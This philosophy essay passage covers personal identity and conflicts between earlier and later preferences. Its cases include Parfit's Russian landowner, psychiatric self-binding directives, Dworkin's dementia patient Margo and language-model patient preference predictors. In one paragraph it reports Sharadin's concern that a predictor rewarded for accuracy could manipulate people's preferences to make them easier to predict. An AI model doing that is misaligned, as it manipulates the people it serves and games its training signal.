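Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss the political version of the problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Digital minds could multiply by copying as fast as the hardware allows, whereas a human population takes decades to double. One person, one vote works tolerably when nobody can create voters quickly, but with digital minds, a faction could win elections by paying for copies of its supporters. Shulman and Bostrom still think that giving no weight to digital minds that have interests could be a moral catastrophe. They argue for changing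 norms and institutions, and for planning which kinds of digital minds to create.

Dividing one vote among the copies would stop the ballot-stuffing, but dividing concern for their welfare the same way seems harsher. If a hundred successors each feel pain, it is hard to accept that each one's pain matters a hundredth as much as Omar's. A designer might therefore divide Ana's votes and her claim on the joint fund among her successors, but give each one's suffering full weight.

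Some people would resist even this for copies that are exactly alike. If a hundred emulations run through the same experiences in step, one could say that there is only one experience, occurring in a hundred places, and that the extra ninety-nine emulations add nothing good or bad. Walker's comparison with *Hamlet* might encourage this thought, since printing another copy doesn't add a play to the world. Bostrom disagreed in *Quantity of Experience* (2006), arguing that two brains in identical states have two experiences. One of his reasons was that in a large enough universe, every possible experience probably occurs somewhere already. If duplicates added nothing, torturing someone would then add no suffering to the world.

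That argument depends on a claim about the size of the universe, but the rule it is meant to refute also has a practical fault. If identical lives count only once, a hundred copies have the weight of one person until something distinguishes them, and then they have the weight of a hundred. An assistant could therefore increase their total weight a hundredfold just by giving each copy a slightly different wall to look at.

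## A landowner who binds his later self

Another of Parfit's cases, from *Reasons and Persons*, involves one man whose ideals change rather than two women with a claim to be Ana. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he asks her to consent. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her. If he loses them, she is to think that he has ceased to exist, and to treat the man who asks as a corrupted later self. By middle age he has lost them, and he asks for her consent. She refuses, because she thinks that only the young man could release her from her promise and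 that he is gone.

### Why only the young man could release her

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, sets out the reasoning behind her refusal, which he takes Parfit to endorse:

1. Only the one who received a promise can release the one who made it.
2. She made her promise to a young socialist.
3. The middle-aged man is so weakly connected to the young socialist that he counts as a different self.
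4. So he cannot release her, and the promise still binds her, as a promise to a dead man would.

Under step 3, the husband is still the same person. He is psychologically continuous with the young man and is the same animal, so psychological theorists and animalists can agree that he is the man she married. Parfit uses "earlier self" and "later self" to describe weak connectedness within a single life. The wife knows who her husband is, and she uses the degree of connectedness to decide which stage of him has authority over the land.

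This fits Parfit's view that Relation R matters, not identity. *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) had already argued that weaker connections between two times in a person's life can reduce how much he deserves punishment for an old crime and how far an old commitment binds him. But that principle seems to weaken the wife's promise as easily as it protects it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that she remains bound if continuity is what matters, that she might not be if connectedness is, and that she has a somewhat reduced duty if both are. The wife concludes that she is still bound despite weak connectedness because she also assumes that a duty can outlast the self to whom she owed it. Many people believe this about promises to the dying, but someone who doesn't share that assumption could accept the whole account of later selves and still sign the revocation.

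### Does the argument prove too much?

Beck accepts, for the sake of argument, that only the recipient can release a promise. He points out that Parfit pairs this rule with another, that nobody can bind someone else by a promise. If the middle-aged man counts as someone else under the first rule, he should also count as someone else under the second. In that case, the young man was trying to sign away another self's inheritance. A defender could answer that the young man made no promise about the land, since he only signed a document and his wife made the promise. This answers Beck's objection as worded, but the young man is still disposing of estates that, by his own account, a different self will inherit.

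The wife has also grown older. Beck supposes that twenty years have passed, and Parfit reports remembering very little of his own life twenty years before he wrote his book. If time has made the husband a new self, it may well have made her one too, and then she is no longer the self who promised. Beck allows that this conclusion may be too quick, since she has kept her ideals and some connections survive. But the husband has also kept many of his memories, character traits and projects, and she made her promise to the whole of her young husband, including the parts that weren't socialist.

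Suppose the wife's connectedness to the woman who promised is 0.6, and her husband's to the young man is 0.3. Perhaps the promise now binds her with 0.6 of its original force, and he has 0.3 of the power to release her. If we subtract his power from her duty, a duty of 0.3 remains. If he can instead cancel 30 per cent of whatever duty she has, 0.42 remains. The choice of rule matters more if both figures are 0.3, because subtraction then leaves nothing and the percentage rule leaves 0.21. Beck says it is anybody's guess whether the two cancel out, and Parfit's theory doesn't specify how to calculate the result. Whatever duty remains, the wife can only sign the revocation or refuse to.

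Beck also applies the reasoning to the marriage. A wedding vow usually lapses when a spouse dies, and Parfit compares the loss of the young self to a death. The Russian's change of politics would then make his wife a widow, and the document gives a widow no power to revoke anything. Parfit could avoid this, since he allows people to make promises to somebody "and all their future selves". But no wording lets a person bind her own future selves, and Beck concludes that nobody can sincerely make a long-term promise on Parfit's view. That seems too strong, because Parfit held that commitments weaken by degrees, not that they all expire. Beck has a stronger objection, which is that Parfit applied the theory to the husband and forgot about everyone else.

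People could also use talk of earlier selves to escape their obligations. A borrower could stop repaying a loan by saying that a younger self took it out. The Russian, meanwhile, gives himself power over decades of a later self's life just by calling his ideals essential, and another young man could do the same with his love of hunting. Parfit can reply that connectedness is a matter of fact, so calling a trait essential doesn't change it. This reply blocks the easiest abuses, but it also weakens the Russian's case, because losing one set of ideals may leave most of his psychology intact.

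Suppose instead that the young man is a reactionary who arranges to evict the peasants, and that in middle age he becomes humane and begs his wife to stop the evictions. Her argument for refusing would be as good as it was in the original story. Few readers would admire her for refusing, so part of the original story's appeal probably comes from sympathy with the peasants. In that version, the wife may simply have good reason to want them to have the land.

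Another defense of her does not divide her husband into selves. Perhaps a person who receives a promise can give up the power to release the promiser, just as someone can make an irrevocable gift. The young man would have given up that power when he asked her to ignore his later requests, and the middle-aged man would lack it because he is the same person. Whether anyone can give up this power depends on how promises work, not on connectedness.

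### One agent, or one story

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied to Parfit without disputing his account of what persons consist of. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, first published in 1989, she grants for argument's sake that no deep fact makes her identical with whoever will occupy her body in the future. She thinks she still has practical reasons to regard that person as the same rational agent. She begins with a single moment, in which someone may want both to stay in bed and to catch a train but has only one body and must do one thing. According to *Practical Identity and Practical Principles* (2019), Korsgaard argues that to decide at all, a person has to regard herself as having one self that responds to reasons and unifies what she does, even though she hasn't discovered such a self by looking inward.

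The same goes for longer stretches of time, because anyone who wants to carry out a rational plan of life has to think of herself as one person throughout it. Pomona College's *Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity* (1999) describes this as a difference between two standpoints. From the theoretical standpoint, Parfit may be right that a life is held together by connections that come in degrees. But agents also have to take the practical standpoint, from which a life has a kind of unity that his theory leaves out.

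On this view, the young Russian's attitude is odd. He plans to give away estates he doesn't yet own, and it is his own plan only if he thinks of the man who will inherit them as himself. Yet he treats that man as an obstacle, as he might treat a greedy cousin. If they are one agent, the older man can reconsider the plan, but he should treat it as his own earlier decision, which he needs a reason to drop. His wife could press him for that reason, but she couldn't tell him he has no standing to ask.

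Korsgaard's argument seems right about projects that need the agent's later cooperation, such as learning the violin. But the Russian signed his document because it doesn't need his later cooperation. People also plan for times when they won't be agents at all, as when they write wills. Even where an agent must see her life as a unity, this doesn't determine how firmly an early decision should hold. She needs some way to revise it to avoid lock-in, though she has no plan if any passing wish can overturn it.

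Under Schechtman's narrative account, the wife can ask more specifically whether the change belongs in the story her husband tells of his life. Schechtman requires that the story fit the basic facts and that its teller can explain parts of it when asked. A husband who says that he managed an estate for ten years, watched two land reforms fail and slowly lost faith in a third has a story in which his old and new ideals both belong to him. If he can say only that he'd like to be rich, his story doesn't explain the change. The wife would have more reason to treat his request as a change of mind in the first case.

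But the same facts can support more than one story. The young man sees the change ahead of him as corruption, while his older self sees it as growing up, and both stories might satisfy Schechtman's requirements. It isn't obvious from her account whose story counts. In practice the older man has an advantage, since he knows how things turned out and is the one present to tell the story.

### Alice and the fast food

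Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe an AI assistant in roughly the wife's position. Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. They use the example to introduce a formal model of changing preferences, and they think it may be unclear whether the assistant should follow her original preference or respect her present autonomy.

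Suppose three months have passed. On every account of identity discussed here, the woman who wants the burger is Alice. Her connectedness to the woman who gave the instruction is also very high, say 0.95. By the reasoning of the Russian's wife, she is therefore still the self to whom the assistant made its commitment, and she can release the assistant from it. The wife's argument would support refusing to let her cancel only after decades. Alice could cancel her instruction at thirty-two but perhaps not at seventy, so it would get harder to cancel as it got older and less relevant, which few users would want.

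A designer could use connectedness the other way round, to weight the earlier stage's preferences. Suppose the Alice who gave the instruction preferred refusal by 10 points, and the Alice who is hungry now prefers the burger by 6. At a connectedness of 0.95, the earlier preference counts for 9.5 and the assistant refuses. Once connectedness falls below 0.6, it counts for less than 6 and the assistant orders. This makes the old instruction fade with time, which is more sensible. But the weight depends on how much Alice has changed overall, while the assistant needs to know whether this particular preference has changed.

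She might be giving in to a craving. It is eleven at night after a bad day, and she still thinks she shouldn't eat the burger. This is weakness of will in the usual philosophical sense, acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Alice's judgement hasn't changed since she gave the instruction, so a refusal would frustrate her request while agreeing with her present values. Alternatively, she may have thought it over and decided that she would rather enjoy her food and accept the risk. A refusal would then set her old values against her present ones. (If her doctor has told her that the diet was never necessary, her values needn't have changed at all, and the Alice who gave the instruction would presumably have cancelled it too.)

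| Rule | Craving | Changed values |
|---|---|---|
| The latest preference decides | Order | Order |
| The first instruction decides | Refuse | Refuse |
| Only the same self can cancel | Order | Order |
| Earlier preference weighted by connectedness of 0.95 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Korsgaard's single agent | Refuse | Order |
| Schechtman's narrative | Probably refuse | Order, if she can explain the change |

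Only the last two rules treat the cases differently. On Korsgaard's view, a craving is something that happens to Alice until she decides to act on it for a reason, whereas a considered change of plan is a decision by the agent who made the plan. A narrative theorist would ask how the change fits with the health scare that led to the instruction. Neither philosopher designed their theory for decisions like ordering dinner, and applying either one requires the assistant to know something it can't easily observe.

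Asking Alice for her reasons is of limited help, since a hungry person can easily find reasons to eat. The assistant could wait until morning and ask again, or look at how she felt after earlier lapses. If it gave in on ten nights and she regretted nine of them the next morning, her latest request is probably another craving. If the regrets stop and she defends her new diet in the morning, she has probably changed her mind. This evidence still favours one stage of Alice, the one who has slept. That seems reasonable for a diet, but a shy person who accepts invitations in the evening and regrets them every morning might be right to accept them.

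### Binding oneself in psychiatry

Some psychiatric patients give their clinicians a similar instruction about much more serious matters. In a *self-binding directive*, a patient consents in advance to compulsory care in a later crisis, even if he refuses it then. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after Homer's hero, who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while he listened to the Sirens. The Netherlands is one of very few jurisdictions with legal provisions for such directives. Its provisions date from 2008, and a new Law on Compulsory Mental Healthcare revised them in 2020.

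Under the Dutch law, the patient must be at least sixteen and able to weigh his own interests in the matter, and an independent doctor or other approved expert must assess whether he can. He and the clinician responsible for his care write down the circumstances in which compulsory care should start and end, what it may consist of and how long it may last. They also state how long the directive is valid. The patient can change or withdraw it before it expires, under the same conditions that applied when he made it.

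When the crisis comes, the directive alone can't override him. An independent psychiatrist examines him, and a public prosecutor petitions a civil judge. According to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025), the judge must find that the patient has a mental disorder, that the disorder creates a risk of harm to him or others, and that the care is proportionate. Care is proportionate if it will probably work, no voluntary or milder option would do, and the harm it prevents justifies the intrusion. Clinicians must otherwise respect the patient's wishes unless he is incompetent, his life is in danger, or he poses a serious risk to others.

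These conditions depend on whether the patient can weigh his interests now and what will happen if nobody intervenes, not on how closely he resembles his earlier self. A landowner who has turned conservative can weigh his interests as well as ever, so the Dutch rules offer his wife no support. They don't help much with Alice either, because she is competent to order a burger whether or not she will regret it.

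van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven Dutch patients who had directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most of the patients and professionals thought the main benefit was greater autonomy, and many valued the chance to intervene early. One patient explained that doctors could otherwise not admit her until she became dangerous, and "I just don't reach that level". This sits awkwardly with the judge's test, which includes a risk of harm. Interviewees also worried about directives that nobody updates, and about deciding when a crisis has begun. Few patients complete a directive, and clinicians rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one, partly because authorisation is so slow and complicated. The patients in the study had heard about it from professionals, so those who had fallen out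 with their clinicians may be missing.

A larger UK survey, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021), asked about the idea in principle. In October 2017, the charity Bipolar UK emailed an online questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 1,131 (5.61 per cent), including carers, completed it. The final sample was 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Respondents read that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, and were asked whether they agreed that an advance care plan should be respected even if its author no longer agrees with it during an episode of illness. Of the 932, 719 (77 per cent) answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes", 120 were neutral and 90 were opposed.

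The researchers then analysed 565 written explanations that were clear enough to classify.

| View of self-binding directives | Respondents | Most common reason or concern |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 (82%) | Distorted thinking when unwell (411) |
| Ambivalent | 37 (7%) | Practical problems (36) |
| Opposed | 65 (12%) | Practical problems (33) |

Some supporters talked rather like the Russian. One wrote of being "a different person with different thoughts, feelings and reactions" when depressed or manic. But most supporters justified overriding that person by saying that illness damages the ability to decide. Gergel and colleagues note that some scholars would let a directive take effect whether or not the patient has lost this ability, or would enforce the patient's long-term values. Most respondents seemed to assume that a directive could take effect only if the patient had lost the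 ability to decide. Of the 65 opponents, 26 believed their thinking during an episode could still be valid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed being manic, felt productive and did not want a psychiatrist to stop the mania.

Because the response rate was low, the true figure for people with bipolar disorder generally may be far from 77 per cent, and the question's opening words could have made people more likely to agree. Most respondents were also probably well when they answered. If so, the survey mainly recorded their views in the state in which they would write a directive, not the state in which clinicians would enforce it. But 62 per cent of those who gave reasons had been in hospital for their mental health, and 34 per cent had been detained there. Many could therefore look back on an episode after it had ended, and some said they were grateful to have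 survived it. The Russian's wife has no comparable evidence, because nothing in the story suggests that her husband will return to socialism and thank her.

Alice's assistant could borrow the Dutch safeguards without treating her as incompetent. She might tell it to refuse fast food only after ten at night, for the next six months, and to drop the rule if she asks it to and repeats the request the next day. A craving would usually pass before then, and if she had really changed her mind, she would have missed only one late-night order. The Russian's arrangement has no expiry date, and he could not cancel it however long he reflected.

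## A patient with dementia and a model trained on her earlier self

A psychiatric patient who signs a self-binding directive can usually look back after the crisis and judge whether the treatment was right. Someone with advanced dementia will not recover, so if her earlier and later wishes conflict, she will never be able to look back and judge which should have been followed.

The case philosophers discuss most is that of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, described in 1991. She listened to the same songs over and over and could not remember her carers' names, but she enjoyed reading and painting. *The problem of value change* (Sergeant, 2024) quotes Firlik calling her "one of the happiest people" he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed an *advance directive*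 years earlier, a document stating how doctors should treat her once she could no longer decide for herself. It refused treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she ever developed Alzheimer's. In his version, Margo now has pneumonia. Antibiotics would cure her, and she would go back to her songs and her painting.

How an assistant should serve Margo depends on whether she is still the same person who signed. If she is, it also depends on which of her preferences the assistant should act on.

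### Dworkin's argument for the directive

Dworkin argued that Margo's interests and her autonomy both count in favour of withholding the antibiotics. People have *experiential* interests in things they enjoy as they happen, such as music or a good meal. They also have *critical* interests in the success of their lives as a whole, such as raising their children well or doing work they respect. A critical interest can concern events a person never experiences. A mother may want her children to thrive after her death, and Dworkin would say her life has gone better if they do. When Margo signed, she thought that years of dementia would spoil her life as a whole. Dworkin thought this judgment still bears on what is good for her, although she has forgotten it.

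Dworkin's argument about autonomy starts by asking why anyone should respect other people's decisions. One reason is that people usually know what is good for them, but this gives the directive little support, because a healthy woman has a poor idea of what dementia is like. We also let people smoke even when they admit that it is bad for them. Dworkin concluded that autonomy protects the capacity to live by one's own character and convictions, which he called the *integrity view*. He thought Margo could no longer exercise this capacity because she had no coherent sense of herself. Respecting her autonomy therefore means respecting her *precedent autonomy*, by following the decisions she made while she still could.

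Dworkin compared Margo with a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions and later begs for one while out of his mind. If the man would recover and be appalled at having received blood, giving it to him would violate his autonomy. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Witness has sane stages before and after the crisis that agree with each other, whereas Margo has only the earlier one. Dworkin conceded that there might be other good reasons to treat a contented woman, but insisted that doctors who did so would be overriding her autonomy.

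### Whether she is the woman who signed

Rebecca Dresser, an American law professor, drew on Parfit to object that the directive might bind someone other than its signer. If dementia has destroyed most of the memories, intentions and values that linked the patient to the signer, the patient may be a different person, and the signer would then have no right to refuse antibiotics for her.

The wife of Parfit's Russian landowner also started from weak connectedness, but she concluded that the older man could not cancel the young man's instructions, whereas Dresser concludes that the younger woman's instructions do not bind the older one. Dresser's inference seems better. The wife could at least claim to owe something to the young man she had made a promise to, but the first duty of Margo's doctors is to the patient in front of them.

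Still, weak connectedness is not enough to make Margo a new person on the usual psychological accounts, which require only continuity for identity. Dementia develops over years, and Margo on Tuesday likes the songs she liked on Monday and has the same habits and affections, so the chain of connections back to the signer is probably unbroken. It might break very late in the disease, but Margo still reads and paints and is nowhere near that stage. Allan Buchanan also pointed out in 1988 that a patient who had lost that much might no longer meet the definition of a person at all, in which case there would be no second person for the directive to wrong.

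Animalism gives an answer that does not depend on measuring connectedness. The organism in the bed has been alive without a break since it signed the directive, so if Margo is a human animal, she is the signer, however much she has forgotten. The main argument for this view is the *thinking-animal argument*, which Eric Olson has done much to develop:

1. There is a human animal in Margo's chair.
2. That animal is thinking, since it is awake and has a working brain.
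3. Margo is the only thinking being in the chair.
4. So Margo is that animal.

Anyone who denies the conclusion has to reject a premise. If the third is false, two beings think each of Margo's thoughts, and she could never tell which of them she was, because the animal would have the same grounds for believing that it was the person. A follower of Lewis can accept two thinkers and add that they share their present stages. Shoemaker rejected the second premise. He held that a being has mental states only if those states are apt to cause further states in that same being. On his view an animal fails this test, because a surgeon could move its cerebrum into another body, and its thoughts would then have their effects there. Parfit's *We Are Not Human Beings* (2012) answers that the animal thinks only because it has a part that thinks, and that each of us is this part. So the argument is not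 conclusive, though it is awkward to deny that an animal with a working brain thinks in the ordinary way.

Suppose that Margo, like Olson's vegetative patient, loses her cerebrum to a cardiac arrest but keeps her brainstem, so that she still breathes and digests food but no longer thinks or feels. On a psychological account, Margo has ceased to exist, although no organism has died. Olson, an animalist, thinks that she still exists without a mental life, as she did when she was an early fetus. An assistant built on his view would still have someone to serve, but because she would have no present preferences, only her earlier ones could guide it.

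The contented Margo wants to go on painting, and she is the same animal who once wanted no antibiotics. Animalism therefore answers Dresser's worry that she may now be a different person, but it doesn't determine which preference should be followed.

Dresser also raised objections that don't depend on identity. Many people don't plan their lives as stories that need a fitting end, and few people who sign directives know what dementia will be like for them. A healthy person who finds a dreaded situation better than she expected can change her mind, and strictly enforcing Margo's directive denies her that freedom.

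### What relatives notice

Relatives of people with dementia often say that the patient has become someone else. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols studied which changes lead relatives to feel this way. They surveyed 248 family members of patients with Alzheimer's, frontotemporal dementia or, for comparison, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Alzheimer's typically damages memory first, frontotemporal dementia often changes social and moral behaviour, and ALS mainly destroys muscle control. The relatives rated the patient's symptoms and changes in character, and answered questions such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

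The relatives perceived the most change in identity in frontotemporal dementia and the least in ALS. When Strohminger and Nichols put the symptoms into one statistical model, damage to moral traits was the main predictor of perceived change, and memory loss had no measurable effect. The perceived change also accounted for the harm the diseases did to the relationship between patient and carer.

This is evidence against the memory criterion as an account of how people ordinarily think. It also suggests that Margo's family would still see her as Margo if she was as kind as before. But a husband who says that his wife seems like a stranger still visits her because she is his wife. An assistant that used such impressions to decide who counts as Margo would stop serving her if she became cruel, but keep serving her if she forgot everything. The findings are more useful to a designer who wants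 to measure connectedness, since they suggest that most people would give shared values more weight than shared memories.

### Which of her preferences counts

*It changes your mind*, a paper about gender and dementia, points out that even if a patient is the same person with new values, we still have to ask whether her original values should take priority. Dworkin's answer assumes that Margo's present wishes are merely experiential. Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), replied that many patients with Alzheimer's can still value things, which is more than wanting them. Roughly, someone who values something thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and she can think this without grasping her whole life story. In one of Jaworska's examples, which Sergeant retells, a patient can't name the day of the week or find her way to the bathroom, but she volunteers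 for research because she believes she should "help her fellow man". Jaworska held that a patient like this can still make the kind of choice that autonomy protects, even if she needs other people's help to carry it out. If Jaworska is right, doctors wouldn't need to fall back on precedent autonomy in such cases.

It is less clear that Margo is such a patient. Firlik mostly describes her enjoyment, and a person can enjoy a song without valuing it. Sergeant thinks she probably qualifies, because she keeps returning to the things that matter to her. He uses Samuel Scheffler's definition, on which a person values something if she believes it is valuable, sees it as a source of reasons and has emotions about it that she finds appropriate. An observer would find it hard to establish whether a woman who can't remember her carers' names meets the second condition.

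Suppose Margo does value her present life. Karin Jongsma, a Dutch bioethicist, argues that Margo's new values still shouldn't override her old ones, because she didn't choose to give the old ones up. Jongsma contrasts such patients with a runner who can't run after an accident and decides to care about other things. Sergeant objects that people don't choose most of their values but get them from their parents, their schools and the people they happen to meet, and that others still respect those values.

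He also describes a teacher called Carl, who watched his grandmother's dementia as a teenager and told his doctor that he would not want life-extending care if he ever stopped recognising his family. A car crash then destroys Carl's memories of his grandmother. When his doctor reminds him of his earlier wishes, he no longer sees why recognising relatives should matter so much. Carl did not choose to forget, but it seems clear that his doctor should respect his new view. This is a good counterexample to the claim that only chosen changes count. It shows less about Margo, because Carl can still understand his old instruction and reject it after the crash. In Sergeant's second version, Carl has Alzheimer's instead and may be unable to compare the two views at all. A defender of Jongsma could say that Margo's inability to make this comparison is what matters, rather than whether she chose to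 change.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan weighs Margo's interests in a way that does not depend on whether she can value things. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he holds that a person survives as long as enough of her brain survives to support consciousness, so Margo is still the signer. But he thinks a person has more reason to care now about a future year the more closely her present mind is connected to the one she will have then. Her *time-relative interest* in living is the value of the time she would gain, discounted where those connections are weak.

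Suppose that the antibiotics would give Margo five more years, each worth 8 points to her when she lives it, and that her connectedness to those years falls as the disease progresses.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the year | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Her present connectedness to it | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Discounted value | 4 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 12 |

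A healthy woman with the same five years ahead of her and a connectedness of 0.9 throughout would have an interest in living of 36. Margo's is a third as strong, though pain she feels today would count in full because no time separates her from it.

The signer also had a stake. If her connectedness to these five years was 0.1, they were worth only 4 to her, and if she counted the damage to her life as a whole at 20, her total was −16. Adding Margo's present 12 gives −4, so the assistant would withhold the antibiotics. If she counted the damage at 14, the sum would be +2 and the assistant would treat Margo. McMahan leaned towards the earlier self because hers was the longer and fuller part of the life. The discount measures how much each stage of the life has at stake, but it does not show that a stake from decades ago should still count once the woman who had it has forgotten it. Dworkin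 and his critics disagree about whether it should.

In 2016 a Dutch nursing-home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had asked for euthanasia in writing while she was competent. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and relatives held her down when she tried to get up during the procedure. A court acquitted the doctor of murder. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal and ruled that a doctor may act on an earlier written request even if the patient can no longer express a will. The request must cover the patient's current situation, though the doctor may use other evidence of what she meant to interpret it. The law's other conditions also apply, including that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Her present behaviour still matters, because it may show that her condition isn't the one she had in mind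 when she wrote the request.

This rule requires both an earlier request and present suffering. A weighted sum would not, because a strong enough earlier preference could outweigh any amount of present happiness. Since Margo is contented, a Dutch doctor could not lawfully end her life, however firmly she had once asked for it. But her imagined directive is only a refusal of treatment, and many countries make such refusals binding. The relative authority of her earlier and present selves can therefore depend on whether her death requires a lethal injection or only withholding medication.

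### A model of the earlier Margo

Few patients leave a directive. If Margo had not signed one, a relative would probably have to decide for her by *substituted judgement*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had capacity, and the claim is that this decision is the right one.

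Relatives often misjudge what a patient would want. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *Patient Preference Predictor*, an algorithm that would guess a patient's wishes from a large survey of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that this would treat the patient as a typical member of a group and ignore her own reasons. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a personalised version, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024).

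The P4 would be a large language model, which is trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers would *fine-tune* it, or train it further, on a smaller collection of text by or about the patient. This might include her medical records, emails, blog posts and social media activity, her answers to questionnaires about treatment, and friends' descriptions of her. The developers could give the medically relevant material more influence by repeating it more often in training. Doctors and relatives would then describe the patient's situation to the model and ask what she would want. The model would also estimate how strongly she would want it and how involved she would want her family to be in the decision. Earp and colleagues call the result a "digital psychological twin". It would be far cruder than an upload, since it would copy her writing rather than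 her brain.

They argue that such a system would only have to beat human surrogates, whose accuracy they describe as close to chance. This seems too harsh. *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (Starke and Jox, 2024) cites the same 2006 review for the claim that fewer than 70 per cent of surrogates predict correctly. The review found an overall accuracy of 68 per cent on hypothetical questions. That is not impressive when lives are at stake, but it is well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question.

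The patient in the proposal's opening example is a woman of 26 in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. She has no current wishes that could conflict with a P4's prediction, but Margo does. The P4's designers would have it favor Margo's earlier values. Replying to a critic in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025), Earp and colleagues explain that the aim is to find the values the patient held when she was last autonomous. They say the aim can't be to respect her current autonomy, because by definition she has none. Jaworska would dispute that claim about current autonomy for some patients.

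The training data may not represent even the last autonomous stage. If Margo wrote 50,000 words a year for twenty years and her carers now record 500 of her words a year, the present Margo supplies about one word in two thousand. In the weighted sum of preferences over a person's stages, each stage would be weighted roughly by how much she happened to write at the time, which nobody would deliberately choose as a rule.

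*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) describes a woman who belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and who often said so herself. Shortly before an accident paralysed her, she told a close friend that she was starting to doubt this, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. If 400 of her messages express the old view and 20 express her doubts, a model that learns from frequency will probably reproduce the old view. To give the doubts equal influence, the developers would have to find those 20 messages, decide that they mattered more, and train on them twenty times as often.

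### The critics and the tests

Marchegiani builds a dilemma on this. If the patient's records contain good evidence of what she wanted, her relatives would do better to read it themselves, with its date and context, than to ask a model that has lost both. If the records contain no such evidence, the model will fill the gap with patterns from its original training data and give an answer that sounds just as confident. The dilemma is weaker when the evidence is spread over thousands of messages, none of which would persuade a reader by itself, because a model might combine them better than a tired relative could. Marchegiani accepts that the accuracy of a P4 without direct evidence is an empirical question, but thinks it would need to be much more accurate to make up for its opacity.

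Marchegiani instead proposes a *Patient Preference Retriever*, a search system that finds passages in the patient's records supporting each side of the decision and quotes them with the date, the source and a link. This would expose more of her private life to her relatives. It would also let them decide how to weigh an email from 2021 against a remark from last week, which the P4 would settle without their knowing.

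Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, doubts that a language model is the right kind of tool. Climate models also make predictions, but nobody would expect one to predict medical preferences, however much data it had. Language models also give different answers when the same question is worded differently, and it is unclear how anyone could check that a given wording elicits what the patient would want. Sharadin also objects on moral grounds that a system rewarded for accurate predictions can succeed either by reporting people's preferences or by changing them into ones that are easier to predict. This danger seems small for a model of Margo's past, which nobody can change now. It would be larger if doctors used a P4 to draft directives for people who are still well, as some commentators have suggested.

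Starke and Jox worry that a model could sound just like the patient even if its answers for or against life support depended on how someone phrased the question. A human surrogate with the same fault would lose everyone's trust. They also doubt that relatives would feel able to disagree with the P4 if it did turn out to be more accurate than they are.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the proponents Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) respond at length to the criticisms published by then. They agree that models are sensitive to wording, but reply that people are too. They don't think a P4 has to understand a patient's reasons, since a relative who knows that Grandpa did not want treatment in a coma has useful information even without knowing why. A P4 might also cite its evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want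 to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. A system that could do this reliably would provide much of what Marchegiani wants from a retriever.

They also think a P4 should predict the choice that best fits a patient's values, even if she would actually have chosen differently. For example, if she would have refused an injection only because she was terrified of needles, the P4 should not refuse it for her. This is sensible, but it makes the model harder to test, because researchers can more easily check a prediction against what people choose than against what their deeper values support.

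Earp and colleagues admit that testing is difficult. A patient who dies can't confirm the prediction, and one who recovers might answer differently than she would have before. They add that in some cases she might not be the same person. They therefore suggest comparing predictors by asking hypothetical questions of people who still have capacity.

The first working predictor used this method. Starke and Jox helped to build it, although they had criticised the P4 a year earlier. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models trained on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing. The models predicted whether a person would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographic data, another used data likely to be in medical records, and the third added more detailed information about personal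 preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, with an average accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. However, they covered only one treatment decision, and none was a language model trained on a person's writing. Earp and colleagues were still working on their own prototype when they published their 2026 reply.

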